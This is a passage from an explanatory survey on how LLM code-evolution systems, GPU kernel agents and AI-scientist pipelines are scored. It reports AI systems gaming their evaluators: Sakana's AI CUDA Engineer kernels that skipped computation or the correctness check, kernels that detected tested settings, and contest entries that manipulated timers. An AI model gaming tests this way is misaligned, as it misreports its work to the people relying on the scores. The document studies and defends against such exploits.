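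In one experiment, ShinkaEvolve designed an agent, a program that calls an LLM several times and combines the answers. The agent had to solve the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, using at most ten calls per problem. The evaluator ran each design three times on the full set. The best design after 75 generations used seven calls per problem. Three "experts" each proposed a solution, a skeptical reviewer checked each one, and a final call combined the results.

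Three runs give 90 answers, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by 1.1 percentage points. If accuracy is around 50%, chance can give a standard deviation of up to about 5 points. The best design from 75 generations was therefore probably somewhat lucky, like the best of the 2,500 probe designs that AlphaEvolve tried for Gemini. Lange and colleagues also tested this design on the 2023 and 2025 competitions and with other LLMs. It again did better than simpler designs, with larger gains on the 2025 problems than on the 2023 ones. They suggest that the LLM may have seen the older problems in training, which would leave less room for improvement.

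ALE-Bench consists of past contests from AtCoder, a Japanese competitive programming site, in which programs look for good approximate solutions to hard optimization problems. In one contest, the goal is to find a polygon that encloses as many mackerel and as few sardines as possible. ShinkaEvolve started from programs written by another AI agent and ran for 50 generations on each of ten problems. It used the score on public test cases to guide its search, and the results were later checked on a private set of cases.

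The average improvement was about 2.3%. On the fish problem, the new program would have placed second in the contest instead of fifth. To check for overfitting, Lange and colleagues ran the five programs with the best public scores on the private cases and took the best private result. This raised the average only from 1,923.5 to 1,927.0, so choosing by public score alone had given nearly the best private result of the five. They were more concerned that the search stayed close to the programs it started from.

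The last task concerns mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token, or piece of text. A router chooses the experts. Without correction it can send nearly everything to a few of them, so developers add a load-balancing term to the quantity that training minimizes. ShinkaEvolve evolved this term, and the evaluator trained a model with 556 million parameters on about 2 billion tokens for each candidate. The fitness score was

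$$r=-(L_{\text{CE}}+L_{\text{imb}}).$$

$L_{\text{CE}}$ measures how badly the model predicts text, and $L_{\text{imb}}$ is the share of the load that would have to move to make all experts equally busy. If two experts handle 70% and 30% of the load, $L_{\text{imb}}$ is 0.2. The researchers chose to value a reduction of 0.01 in either quantity equally. The scores are always negative, so OpenEvolve's template would reward crashes on this task.

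The search, limited to 30 iterations, found an addition to a widely used load-balancing term. The addition acts only on experts that receive less than 0.1% of the load, whereas an equal split among the 64 experts would give each 1.6%. The small model was a proxy for the much larger ones that companies train. As a later check, Lange and colleagues used the new term to train a 2.7-billion-parameter model on 29 billion tokens. Sakana AI's announcement, *ShinkaEvolve*, reports a 5.81% reduction in inefficient routing and 1.73% better results on seven benchmarks. The larger model had a similar design, so these results are weaker evidence about models with a different one.

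Team Unagi also used ShinkaEvolve during the 2025 ICFP Programming Contest, an annual international competition, and won. Lange and colleagues report that it made the team's solver up to ten times as fast and contributed to the victory. The researchers did not control the problem or the judging, so the win is stronger evidence that ShinkaEvolve is useful than another packing record would be. It doesn't show how much of the victory came from ShinkaEvolve, because the team wrote the original solver and the tenfold speedup is only the best case. The contest placing came later and was not used to select programs.

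### Scoring computer systems research

Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Barbarians at the Gate*, argue that research on computer systems suits this method especially well. A researcher can often judge a new scheduling or placement rule by running it on a fixed workload and measuring the outcome. They used OpenEvolve on problems that included these four:

| Problem | What scored the candidates | Gain |
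|---|---|---|
| Using cheap "spot" cloud machines that the provider can take back at any time | Cost in a simulator that replays recorded availability | About 7% more savings on average than a published rule |
| Placing a model's experts on GPUs | Simulated balance, and running time of the placement program | About five times as fast as an unpublished in-house version, with similar balance |
| Ordering table rows and columns for SQL queries that call an LLM | Calculated reuse of earlier work on stored tables, and running time of the ordering program | About three times as fast, with similar reuse |
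| Scheduling database transactions | Calculated total time of the schedule | Shorter schedules than a greedy rule when all transactions are known in advance |

None of these searches tested its candidates on a live cloud service or database. Two of them measured running time, but only for the program that makes the decision. The evolved placement program was about five times faster, taking 3.7 milliseconds instead of 19.6, but a service that rearranged its experts once a minute would save only about 0.03% of the time. The faster program might still be valuable if it let the service rearrange them much more often.

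Cheng and colleagues warn that a search can overfit to a narrow set of workloads or exploit gaps in the evaluator, and that a simulator must be accurate enough for its results to hold in practice. The benchmark version of the transaction task has such a gap, because it doesn't check for skipped transactions.

### Two systems named CodeEvolve

Two different systems are called CodeEvolve. One speeds up business software written in Java and in Apex, Salesforce's programming language. Each rewrite has to pass checks before its speed counts. The system's average speedup across seven functions was 15.22x.

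The average depends heavily on how one calculates it. Seven speedups with an ordinary average of 15.22 add up to about 106.5. They could all be near 15, or six functions could be twice as fast and the seventh 94.5 times as fast. AlgoTune uses the harmonic mean instead, which divides the number of functions by the sum of the inverse speedups. In the second case it would be

$$\frac{7}{6\times\frac12+\frac1{94.5}}\approx2.3.$$

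As with the Gemini training kernel, the whole application's gain depends on how much of its running time these functions take. The speedup of individual functions is measured by running real code on hardware, so it is closer to practice than a packing score, but it is not a live metric.

The other CodeEvolve is a general framework tested mainly on mathematical problems. *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção and Ferreira, 2025) reports that the framework matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems. Under matched conditions, it did better than OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine. With the open-weight LLM Qwen3-Coder-30B, it beat AlphaEvolve's published score on two circle-packing problems at about a tenth of the cost of using a group of leading closed models.

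The comparison under matched conditions is better evidence about the search method than a comparison with AlphaEvolve's published results. Those results came from different LLMs and a different budget, so comparing against them shows only which system found the better object.

### Shared tasks and fair comparisons

Researchers have since collected such tasks into common test suites. Researchers at Berkeley, Stanford and the company Bespoke Labs report that their framework, SkyDiscover (2026), matched or exceeded AlphaEvolve and the best human results on six of eight mathematical tasks and all six systems tasks. On 172 programming problems, its median score was about 34% higher than those of OpenEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and GEPA.

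Even on shared tasks, luck can decide which method looks better. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, from September 2026, Oved and colleagues compared search strategies at different budgets on five common tasks. The transaction-skipping exploit appeared in two of one strategy's forty runs. At that rate, a team that ran the strategy once would have a 5% chance of seeing the exploit, compared with 14% for a team with three runs and 40% for a team with ten. If each team published only its best result, the team with ten runs would often seem to have a better method, even though all three had used the same one. If the exploit produced that result, the team's program would also be worse than the others', because it would skip transactions.

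Giving every system the same number of evaluations makes a comparison only partly fair. In circle packing, one candidate may place the circles directly while another spends minutes running an optimizer, and both count as one evaluation. A fair comparison would also need the same LLM, time limit, prompt and checker, and enough repeated runs to show how much the results vary.

Reusing tasks also makes it harder to tell what people score in practice. The signal-filter task is now a SkyDiscover benchmark, and JustinTX's description of it has the same five signals and weights as OpenEvolve's. The task is in the mathematics folder, although its scorer runs a filter on simulated data and does not prove anything. If ten papers used this task, counting papers would give ten mathematical scorers instead of one simulator.

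The tasks in public benchmarks are also a biased sample. A scorer is easy to share if it runs quickly on any computer and gives the same answer every time. A company's order database, a rare chip or a service with real customers can't go into a public repository, so public benchmarks probably underrepresent measurements on specialized hardware and in live services. The contest solver and the business functions in Java and Apex suggest that people use these systems on their own code. The mix of scorers in published benchmarks would stay the same even if most users had switched to measuring running time on their own machines.

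## GPU kernel agents: correctness tests and measured speed

A benchmark for GPU kernels needs the right chip, while most public benchmarks for these systems run on any computer. A kernel is a small program that a graphics processor (GPU) runs on thousands of threads at once, such as the code that multiplies two matrices. AI models spend most of their running time in kernels. PyTorch, a library many researchers use to write these models, comes with a kernel for each common operation, but an LLM can sometimes write a faster one for a particular job. One common method is to fuse two operations so the chip doesn't have to write an intermediate result to memory and read it back.

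A new kernel is useful only if it computes the same thing as the old one and takes less time. Its scorer therefore has two parts. The first runs the kernel and a trusted reference on the same test inputs and checks that the outputs agree within a tolerance. The second measures the kernel's running time on the GPU. The correctness test is a gate, and the speed is the fitness score. *K-Search* (2026) combines them in one formula:

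$$J=s\cdot\frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{p}\cdot 100.$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a correct kernel and 0 for an incorrect one, $p$ is the kernel's running time, and $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the running time of the best existing kernel. A correct kernel that takes 0.4 milliseconds when the best existing kernel takes 1 millisecond scores 250, while an incorrect kernel scores 0 regardless of its speed.

### KernelBench and fast_p

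KernelBench, a benchmark from Stanford University, is the usual test for LLMs that write kernels. It has 250 tasks, each a piece of PyTorch code to speed up: 100 single operations, 100 short sequences of operations, and 50 complete neural networks. Its main measure, fast_p, is the share of tasks for which the kernel is correct and more than $p$ times as fast as the baseline. For $N$ tasks,

$$\text{fast}_p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1\left(\text{correct}_i \text{ and speedup}_i>p\right).$$

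Suppose a model writes four kernels. Three are correct and run at 0.8, 1.3 and 2.5 times the baseline's speed, and one gives wrong answers. The share of correct kernels, fast_0, is 75%. Two of the four are both correct and faster than the baseline, so fast_1 is 50%. Only one is correct and more than twice as fast, so fast_2 is 25%. The wrong kernel counts in the total for all three scores.

Fast_p limits the influence of extreme values. If the scorer wrongly credited the best of those kernels with a 100-fold speedup, fast_2 would still be 25%, but the average speedup of the three correct kernels would jump from 1.5 to 34. Fast_p would make a poor fitness score, though, because a search on one task has to distinguish a kernel that is 1.3 times as fast from one that is 1.4 times as fast. Kernel agents therefore select by running time or speedup, and researchers calculate fast_p afterward.

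### Tolerances and timers

Two correct kernels seldom give identical outputs. A computer rounds after every addition, so the last digits of a sum depend on the order of the numbers, and a faster kernel often adds them in a different order. Xing, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *FlashInfer-Bench*, a benchmark of kernels for running LLMs, accept an output $y$ if every element satisfies

$$|y-y_{\text{ref}}|\le \epsilon_{\text{abs}}+\epsilon_{\text{rel}}\,|y_{\text{ref}}|.$$

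With $\epsilon_{\text{abs}}=10^{-4}$ and $\epsilon_{\text{rel}}=5\times10^{-4}$, the output may differ by 0.0011 where the reference value is 2, but by only 0.0001 where it is 0. Low-precision number formats cause larger rounding errors, so for kernels that use them the scorer can require only, for example, 95% of the elements to pass. If a kernel picks words at random, the scorer runs it many times and checks each word's frequency against its correct probability.

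A tolerance can also let a wrong kernel pass. If all the correct outputs are around 0.005 and the tolerance is 0.01, a kernel that always returns zero passes. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found flaws of this kind in KernelBench and removed 43 tasks from its own version. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's makers, lists the reasons. One of them is that some tasks were flawed because the correct answer was a constant. Softmax, for instance, turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to one, so the average of four such shares is always 0.25. A kernel that ignores its input and writes 0.25 is correct every time, so more test inputs would not expose it.

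Timing has its own difficulties, starting with noise. FlashInfer-Bench reserves the GPU for one kernel at a time, does some untimed warm-up runs, and averages the timed runs that follow. Che and Peng (2026), in *KernelBrain*, a system from Microsoft, time most candidates only roughly and save the careful measurements for the best ones. The main part of their score is

$$\frac{10^6}{\text{running time in microseconds}},$$

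so a kernel that takes 50 microseconds scores 20,000. In the first round of a search for attention kernels, the fastest candidate was about 31 times as fast as the slowest, and rough timing was enough to eliminate the weak ones. Candidates for softmax differed by a factor of only about 1.3, so noise could more easily change their order.

Starting a kernel also takes time, which matters if the kernel is very short. If starting it takes 5 microseconds and the computation takes 8, a new kernel that halves the computation time reduces the total from 13 to 9 microseconds, so the measured speedup is 1.44-fold instead of twofold. Dozens of KernelBench tasks were this short on an H100, an Nvidia GPU, so the Stanford lab made them larger. The running time of one simple operation increased from 0.013 to 6.97 milliseconds.

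The most serious errors come from kernels that skip the computation or hide part of it from the timer. Scaling Intelligence Lab describes kernels that compute nothing but pass because the scorer reads their output from memory that still holds the reference's result. Other kernels do part of the computation where the timer doesn't measure it. The lab recommends checking results against the limits of the hardware. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an H100 can do at most about 990 trillion per second in the usual 16-bit format. The multiplication therefore needs at least 0.138 milliseconds, and any shorter time must be an error. This check can catch a cheat without identifying how it works, but it misses any cheat whose reported speed is physically possible.

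Researchers disagree on whether a kernel that only calls an existing library counts as cheating. The Stanford lab says it does, because it sidesteps the task of writing GPU code. Xing and colleagues saw agents submit such kernels and match the baseline's speed. They recommend forbidding library calls when training a model, so that the model learns to write kernels, but allowing them when the goal is to make a program fast.

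### The AI CUDA Engineer

Sakana AI, the company that later released ShinkaEvolve, announced the AI CUDA Engineer on 20 February 2025. CUDA is Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. According to the announcement, quoted in Import AI (2025), the AI CUDA Engineer discovered kernels with "speedups as high as 10—100x" over PyTorch's native and compiled versions.

*The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with four stages. An LLM first rewrote the PyTorch code in a simpler form and then translated it into a CUDA kernel whose output matched the reference. An evolutionary search then made the kernel faster, and the system kept the results as examples for related tasks. During the search, the system discarded incorrect kernels and showed the LLM up to five correct ones, ordered by running time on an H100 from slowest to fastest.

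The report's typical speedups were much smaller than its headline. The median speedup over PyTorch was 1.34x across all 250 tasks, and 1.52x across the 186 where the new kernel was at least as fast as PyTorch. The report also listed speedups of 50x or more for a few operations.

Sakana AI published more than 17,000 kernels that it described as verified, so outsiders could examine them. Within four days, a Twitter user had found that some were bogus. The system had exploited the way the evaluation code handled memory and, in some cases, avoided the correctness check. Sakana AI confirmed this and mentioned other exploits in the benchmark's tasks in a statement later added to the news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. The company said it had made the scorer more robust, promised to revise the paper and its results, and apologized to readers.

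As in the transaction-scheduling benchmark, the loop's design made the problem worse. A kernel that does no work runs faster than one that does the computation, so once it passed the correctness test, the system would show it to the LLM as the best example to learn from.

### A stricter benchmark

The company's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, September 2025), tested an improved version of the system on KernelBench's 200 single operations and short sequences. The average speedup was 3.13x, but it fell to 1.49x when tasks with known loopholes were excluded. If about 40 of the 200 tasks had loopholes, the average speedup on those tasks must have been nearly 10x. Some of the false speedups were between 50x and 120x.

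The paper's new benchmark, robust-kbench, tests each kernel on several input sizes and several sets of starting values, whereas KernelBench used a single configuration per task. It also times kernels in more than one way. Its tasks come from working networks, such as a small image classifier and the Llama language model, and include the backward pass, a calculation used to train a model but not to run it. On these tasks, the system produced forward-pass kernels up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch's, with smaller speedups on the backward pass.

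The new system also uses LLMs as judges, but only to choose which kernels to test on a GPU. Compiling a kernel takes at least a minute, so in each round three LLM judges look for errors in eight proposals, and only the four with the most votes are tested. On small sets of examples, half correct and half incorrect, the judges were right 73% to 82% of the time. That is too unreliable for them to decide on their own whether a kernel is correct, but acceptable for a first filter, because the GPU tests still reject any wrong kernel that gets through. The filter may also discard some good kernels.

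### Faster kernels in whole programs

A kernel can be correct and faster in a test without making a complete program faster. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) tested how often this happens in *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an ICLR workshop study. They had three LLMs (Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5) search for 100 steps on each of 43 kernel tasks, with three runs per set-up. The search selected kernels by their speed in isolation. They then put each optimized kernel into a complete model and measured how fast the model trained.

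In 73.8% of cases, the kernel was faster in isolation but did not speed up training, or it failed in the full model. Without any countermeasure, the rates were 70.5% for GPT-5.1-Codex, 81.0% for Gemini and 84.0% for Claude. Longer searches widened the gap between the share of tasks that improved in isolation and the share that improved in training, from 26.4 percentage points at step 10 to 57.8 at step 100.

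The study calls all these cases reward hacking, which seems too broad. Suppose a kernel accounts for 2% of training time and a legitimate improvement makes it 1.3 times as fast. Training then speeds up by less than 0.5%, which noise or the overhead of connecting the new kernel could easily hide. The 73.8% figure is better evidence of how often gains failed to transfer than of how often a kernel exploited the scorer.

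*SpecBench* (2026) also had the models review their own search for signs of cheating. In the full results, given in an appendix, the rate fell from 78.5% to 59.1% when a review followed every new best score. When reviews were random, the rate was 61.5% with a 15% chance of a review at each step, but 81.6% at 10% and 79.9% at 20%. There is no obvious reason why only the middle setting would work, so chance probably explains part of the difference.

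In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), a system repeatedly rewrote its agents' software and kept the versions that earned better grades on tasks other than kernels. When tested on 38 combinations of kernel and training setting, later agents exploited the scorer less often than earlier ones, even though no one had selected against this behavior. The study doesn't identify which rewrites made the difference.

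*FastKernels* (2026) reports that kernels with high benchmark scores routinely slow down LLM servers, the programs that answer users' requests. It attributes this to the benchmarks' artificial inputs, simplified interfaces and tests that run a single kernel on a single GPU.

FlashInfer-Bench addresses the first of these problems by testing kernels on recorded inputs. Xing and colleagues ran three LLMs in SGLang, a widely used server, on prompts from real conversations and recorded the inputs to each kernel. This produced 1,600 workloads for 41 kernels. An agent's score still measures only the kernel it optimizes, but on the kinds of input that a server produces.

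They also put three versions of one kernel into the server, including the expert-written original. The figures below are for batches of 64 requests.

| Kernel | Time in isolation | Time for the full response |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0112 ms | 934 ms |
| Written by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0160 ms | 939 ms |
| Written by GPT-5 | 0.0247 ms | 1,055 ms |

Xing and colleagues conclude that a kernel's efficiency carries over directly to the whole system, but in their results only the order of the kernels carried over, not the size of the effect. Compared with the original, the GPT-5 kernel added about 2.8 times as much running time as the Gemini kernel did, but delayed the response about 24 times as much. Each response time is an average over only four requests. Neither generated kernel beat the original at this batch size, so the table shows that slower kernels can slow a server down but does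 not show whether a faster one would speed it up.

### Wins that failed on new settings

Gallego (2026), in *Gaming Without an Attacker*, examined whether a kernel that wins on the tested settings also wins on a similar setting that the search never used. The 22 tasks came from scientific computing and cryptography, and all ran on an Apple M1 Pro, the chip on which OpenEvolve's developers timed their attention kernel. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each ran a very simple search. In every round, the LLM rewrote the current kernel, and the new version replaced it only if it scored higher.

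The fitness score was the geometric mean, across the tested settings, of the kernel's speed as a fraction of the fastest speed the hardware allows. A wrong answer on any setting reduced the score to zero. After the search, Gallego ran the final kernel once on a held-out setting, such as a new input size or a different cryptographic standard.

Of 65 searches, 53 improved speed by at least 5% on the tested settings. In 16 of those 53 (30%), the speedup did not carry over to the held-out setting. Gallego examined each of the 16 to find out why. In the examples below, speeds are relative to the starting kernel, which has a speed of 1.

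| Reason for the failure | Cases | Example: tested speed | Example: held-out speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The kernel was tuned to the tested settings | 9 | 8.14 | 0.90 |
| The kernel gave wrong answers on other settings | 2 | 36.5 | Wrong output |
| The method suited only the tested kind of data | 3 | 6.87 | 1.02 |
| The hardware left no room for improvement | 2 | 1.40 | 1.01 |

Nobody had told the models to cheat, and they never saw the held-out measurements. In many of the failures, the kernel checked which setting it was running, then used tuned code for the tested settings and slow or wrong code for the others. Reading the kernel would not always reveal the problem. One winner contained no such check but relied on a rewritten routine that each thread used three times in the tested mode and 15 times in the held-out mode. In the held-out mode, the threads ran out of fast storage, and the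 kernel ran at about a third of its original speed.

The 30% includes two kernels that had no fault, because the held-out setting already ran close to the hardware's limit. Without them, the rate is 14 of 53 wins, or 26%. The 30% also leaves out four kernels that passed the held-out test with special code for it. The descriptions of three tasks had disclosed the held-out setting by mistake. When Gallego reran these tasks without the disclosure, no kernel contained such code, and one model's held-out speed fell from 2.31 to 0.68. If the two faultless kernels are excluded and these four are counted, 18 of the 53 wins (34%) had a flaw that came from fitting the test.

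Averaging speedups across settings can also reward a kernel that is slower on most of them. For example, a kernel that is 1.57 times as fast as the old one on the smallest of three grids and 4% slower on the other two has a geometric mean speedup of 13%. One winning kernel, for a physics simulation, was slower on both of the larger grids in its test, but the search kept it because it was faster on the small one.

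Gallego also derives a limit on how much such a search can inflate its score. The limit grows with $\sqrt{k/N}$, where $k$ is the number of bits of feedback the search receives and $N$ is the number of test cases. If each round reveals only whether the new kernel beat the old one, $k$ is the number of rounds, so quadrupling the rounds doubles the limit unless the test set also grows. This fits the widening gap that Zhao and colleagues found, although their search received far more than one bit per step.

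The 30% and 73.8% figures are compatible because Gallego tested kernels in isolation on new settings, while the workshop study tested them inside complete models, where even a correct and general kernel may make too little difference to measure.

### KernelEvolve at Meta

Tuning a kernel to particular settings is a fault when the task calls for general code, as Gallego's did, but it is much less of a problem for a company that knows which settings it will use. *KernelEvolve* (2025), a paper from Meta, describes a system that writes kernels for hundreds of the company's models, including those that rank advertisements. The models run on Nvidia and AMD GPUs and on MTIA, Meta's own AI chip.

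KernelEvolve searches a tree of kernels, each a revision of an earlier one. Like *K-Search*, it scores correct kernels by their speedup, here over the compiled PyTorch version, and gives zero to kernels that crash or produce wrong outputs. It runs candidates in isolation on pools of machines with the target chips, using input sizes from Meta's production models but not requests from real users.

The paper's most detailed example is a kernel for one-dimensional convolution, which the models use to summarize a person's recent activity. On an H100, with the largest production input size and the lower of two precisions, the kernel was 2.30 times as fast as PyTorch's standard version, but only 1.62 times as fast as that version with an optimization engineers already knew. On a much larger input size chosen at random, it ran at 0.63 times the speed of the standard version and 0.49 times the speed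 of the optimized one.

A kernel that is faster only for some sizes would have counted as a failure to transfer in Gallego's experiment. At Meta it does little harm, because the software uses the new kernel only for sizes where it was faster in tests and otherwise uses the chip maker's library. This works as long as Meta tests the sizes its models use and repeats the tests when the models change.

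A measured speedup depends on the baseline as well as the input. For the same convolution, the new kernel was 6.54 times as fast as PyTorch's standard version on MTIA but only 1.75 times as fast on AMD's MI300. Much of that difference probably reflects how well engineers had already optimized PyTorch for each chip. The paper's largest speedup, 17 times, was also on MTIA.

Meta's *KernelEvolve*, an engineering post from April 2026, reports results for complete models. One advertising model could handle over 60% more requests on Nvidia GPUs, and another trained over 25% faster on MTIA. If GPU time limited the first model, the time per request fell by at least 37.5%, so the replaced kernels must have taken at least that share of the original time. Meta measured these gains after choosing the kernels and does not say whether it did so on live traffic. The code now handles trillions of requests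 a day, but Meta did not use live traffic to choose the kernels.

Meta's post describes the correctness check as bitwise, meaning outputs must match exactly, but the check described in the paper allows small numerical differences. The post also states that KernelEvolve's kernels were faster than PyTorch's on all 250 KernelBench tasks, while the paper presents the 100% pass rate on those tasks as a correctness result.

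Speedup can also be a poor measure of a kernel's value. If MTIA lacks a kernel for just one of the steps that prepare a model's input, Meta has to run that preparation on separate servers. In one example, the slowest 1% of requests took at least 97 milliseconds with the extra servers, compared with 61 milliseconds when the program that sent the request prepared the data itself. A correct kernel that is no faster than its baseline scores only 1 but could remove the need for those servers, while a kernel that scores 2 might save only a few microseconds.

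### The 2026 contest

The FlashInfer contest at the MLSys 2026 conference was an outside test of kernel agents. *SyFI Team Wins CUDA Kernel Agent Contest at MLSys 2026* (Kamahori, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports that the contest received 245 submissions. The organizers judged kernels for correctness and speed on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, using workloads typical of LLM servers. They scored individual kernels, not a complete model or a service in use.

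The University of Washington team won three awards, including first place in a category where agents had to work without human direction. Agents wrote every line of the team's kernels. They first produced a correct version in Triton, a language that leaves many hardware details to the compiler, then translated it into CUDA and repeatedly measured and revised it. This process is closer to a programmer's routine than to an evolutionary search, but it uses the same feedback. In the category that allowed human direction, team members chose what the agents worked on next. One of their example hints was to adapt the kernel to the workload with the smallest speedup. Such advice helps in a contest, but it also fits the kernel more closely to the contest's own test.

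*We Let Agents Compete and They Tried to Cheat*, an ICML 2026 paper, describes live contests with public evaluation code, in which some entries manipulated the timer or received physically impossible scores. The researchers' defence, KernelGuard, combines fixed rules, checks against hardware limits and an LLM that looks for new exploits. When the LLM reports an exploit with high confidence, the system turns the finding into a fixed rule, which takes less compute to apply and is easier for people to inspect.

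### What changed from 2025 to 2026

GPU kernel agents included running time on a real chip in the fitness score from the start. The AI CUDA Engineer did so in February 2025, and so did AlphaEvolve's search for Gemini's training kernels, which Google reported that May. Later systems changed the test inputs and the checks around the measurement much more than the measurement itself.

| System | Inputs during the search | Fitness score | Check after the search |
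|---|---|---|---|
| AI CUDA Engineer, February 2025 | One configuration per task | Running time on an H100 | Outsiders read the published kernels |
| KernelEvolve, December 2025 | Sizes from production models | Speedup on Nvidia, AMD or MTIA chips | Speed of complete models |
| FlashInfer-Bench, January 2026 | Workloads recorded from an LLM server | Speedup on a B200, a Blackwell GPU | Response time of the server |
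| Gallego's experiment, August 2026 | Several configurations per task | Share of the M1 Pro's top speed | One held-out configuration |

Scorers for GPU kernels used both correctness tests and measured speed from the beginning, rather than moving from unit tests to measured performance. Researchers have since put much of their effort into better correctness tests, because a measured speed means little if the kernel hasn't done the required computation. The test inputs have also become more realistic, though this is a smaller change than scoring by live traffic would be.

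None of these systems selects kernels by their effect on a complete model, probably because measuring that effect would take too long. A kernel runs in microseconds or milliseconds, so a scorer can time it repeatedly. A training run takes far longer, and one better kernel may change its duration so little that a search would need many runs to detect the difference.

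## AI-scientist pipelines: benchmark scores, model judges and peer review

AI-scientist pipelines try to automate a research project from the first idea to the write-up. They tend to use different scorers at different stages, because research ideas and finished papers can't be measured as directly as a kernel's running time. A pipeline might have an LLM compare ideas, use measured results to compare experiments, and grade the paper with a simulated peer review. Some pipelines are evolutionary and build new candidates from the best earlier ones, while others run a fixed series of steps and grade only the end product. Some candidates are programs, but others are hypotheses written in prose, which can't be executed.

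### The AI Scientist's automated reviewer

Sakana AI and its academic partners released The AI Scientist in August 2024. It worked only on machine learning, where experiments run entirely on a computer. A person supplied a code template that reproduced a training run of a known algorithm. The LLM proposed ideas for changing it, dropped any that were too similar to published work, ran the planned experiments in order and wrote a paper. An automated reviewer graded the finished paper, so the grade was not used to choose the paper's experiments.

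*The AI Scientist* (2024) describes a reviewer built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The reviewer read the manuscript's text, reconsidered its assessment over five rounds, and combined five separate reviews. Its decisions matched the conference's on 70% of 500 papers submitted to ICLR 2022, a machine-learning conference. Human reviewers had reached 73% in an experiment at another conference, NeurIPS 2021.

Accuracy is a poor measure here because conferences reject most papers, so a reviewer that rejects everything can score well. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) covers both versions of the system and reports fuller results for a later reviewer. In the table, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of accepted papers that the reviewer also accepts and the share of rejected papers that it also rejects.

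| Reviewer | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Rejected papers it accepts | Accepted papers it rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans, NeurIPS 2021 | 73% | 66% | 17% | 52% |
| Automated, papers from 2017–2024 | 65% | 69% | 45% | 17% |
| Automated, papers from 2025 | 63% | 66% | 52% | 17% |
| Rejecting everything, 2017–2024 | 65% | 50% | 0% | 100% |

The 2025 papers are the cleaner test because the LLM could not have seen their decisions in training. The automated reviewer matches human reviewers on balanced accuracy, but it wrongly accepts more papers and wrongly rejects fewer. Suppose a conference receives 100 papers and accepts 32. At the 2025 error rates, the automated reviewer would accept 27 of those 32 and 35 of the other 68, so only 43% of its acceptances would match the conference's. A human reviewer with the NeurIPS error rates would accept 15 of the 32 and 12 of the 68, for a match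 of 57%. An acceptance from the automated reviewer is therefore weak evidence of quality. Its rejections are more informative, since the conference would have accepted only about five of the 38 papers it rejected.

Yamada and colleagues also compare reviewers by F1 score, which combines the share of papers that should be accepted that a reviewer accepts with the share of its acceptances that are correct. The automated reviewer scores 0.67 on the 2025 papers, and the humans score 0.49 in the NeurIPS experiment. But random decisions score 0.48 on the 2025 papers, so the humans' lower score is probably due in large part to the smaller share of accepted papers in the NeurIPS experiment.

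The team then used the reviewer to compare versions of The AI Scientist. Its grades rose with newer LLMs and with more computing time per paper. Part of the rise is surely real improvement, but newer LLMs may also write in a style that an LLM reviewer grades more highly. The grades alone don't show how much of the rise comes from each.

### Tree search and a workshop

*The AI Scientist-v2* (April 2025) dropped the human-written templates. Its developers had found that the first version's experiments were often short-sighted, so they replaced the fixed sequence with a tree search over experiment code. The search has four stages: a first working version, tuning of its settings, the main experiments, and ablations, which remove parts of a method to see what each contributes. The best-performing code from one stage becomes the starting point for the next.

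An LLM chooses the best working code based on the measured results, how training progressed and the quality of the plots. The measurements affect which experiments survive only through the LLM's assessment. The system also writes the experiment code, so a mistake in how that code measures success could distort the search as well as the paper.

The team later submitted three generated papers for human review, with the organizers' consent, at an ICLR 2025 workshop on disappointing results in deep learning. The reviewers knew that some of the 43 papers they reviewed were AI-generated, but not which ones. One of the three received scores of 6, 7 and 6, above the workshop's average acceptance threshold, and the organizers said they would very likely have accepted it. The team withdrew it, as planned for any accepted paper. The other two papers fell short of acceptance.

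This was the first fully AI-generated paper to pass such a review, but the workshop was much less selective than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions rather than 32%. At that rate, three typical submissions would have a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and about two would be accepted on average. The team judged that none of its three papers was good enough for the main conference.

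People also selected the most promising outputs at each stage, checking that the idea suited the workshop, that the code ran and implemented the idea, and that the formatting was correct. Yamada and colleagues point out that the system would have produced the same papers without this filtering, along with others and at a higher total cost. That is true, but the one-in-three success rate is for papers that people had picked, and a typical output would presumably have done worse.

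Later pipelines use the reviewer during the research process. *DiscoveryAgent* (November 2026) lets the user set how often an automated reviewer comments on the work. The reviewer is off while the system explores a dataset and on when it tests a specific hypothesis. At the start of each run, an LLM writes the reviewer's instructions to suit the task, for example by stressing causal rigor in epidemiology. Because the instructions vary, grades from different runs are hard to compare. The system saves the instructions for people to inspect afterward.

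### Google's tournament of hypotheses

Google's Co-Scientist gives a model judge a much larger role. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a group of LLM agents that work toward a research goal written by a scientist in plain language. Some agents propose hypotheses, others criticize or refine them, and a ranking agent compares them in a tournament. In a match, the LLM simulates a scientific debate about two hypotheses and picks a winner. The system is evolutionary, but its candidates are text.

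The tournament produces Elo ratings, which AlphaProof Nexus also used to rank its unfinished proofs. Each hypothesis starts at 1,200. If hypotheses A and B have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected share of wins for A is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}.$$

A hypothesis rated 1,300 should beat one rated 1,200 in 64% of matches. After each match, points transfer from the loser to the winner, and more points transfer after an upset. With a setting common in chess, the favorite in this example would gain about 12 points by winning and lose about 20 by losing.

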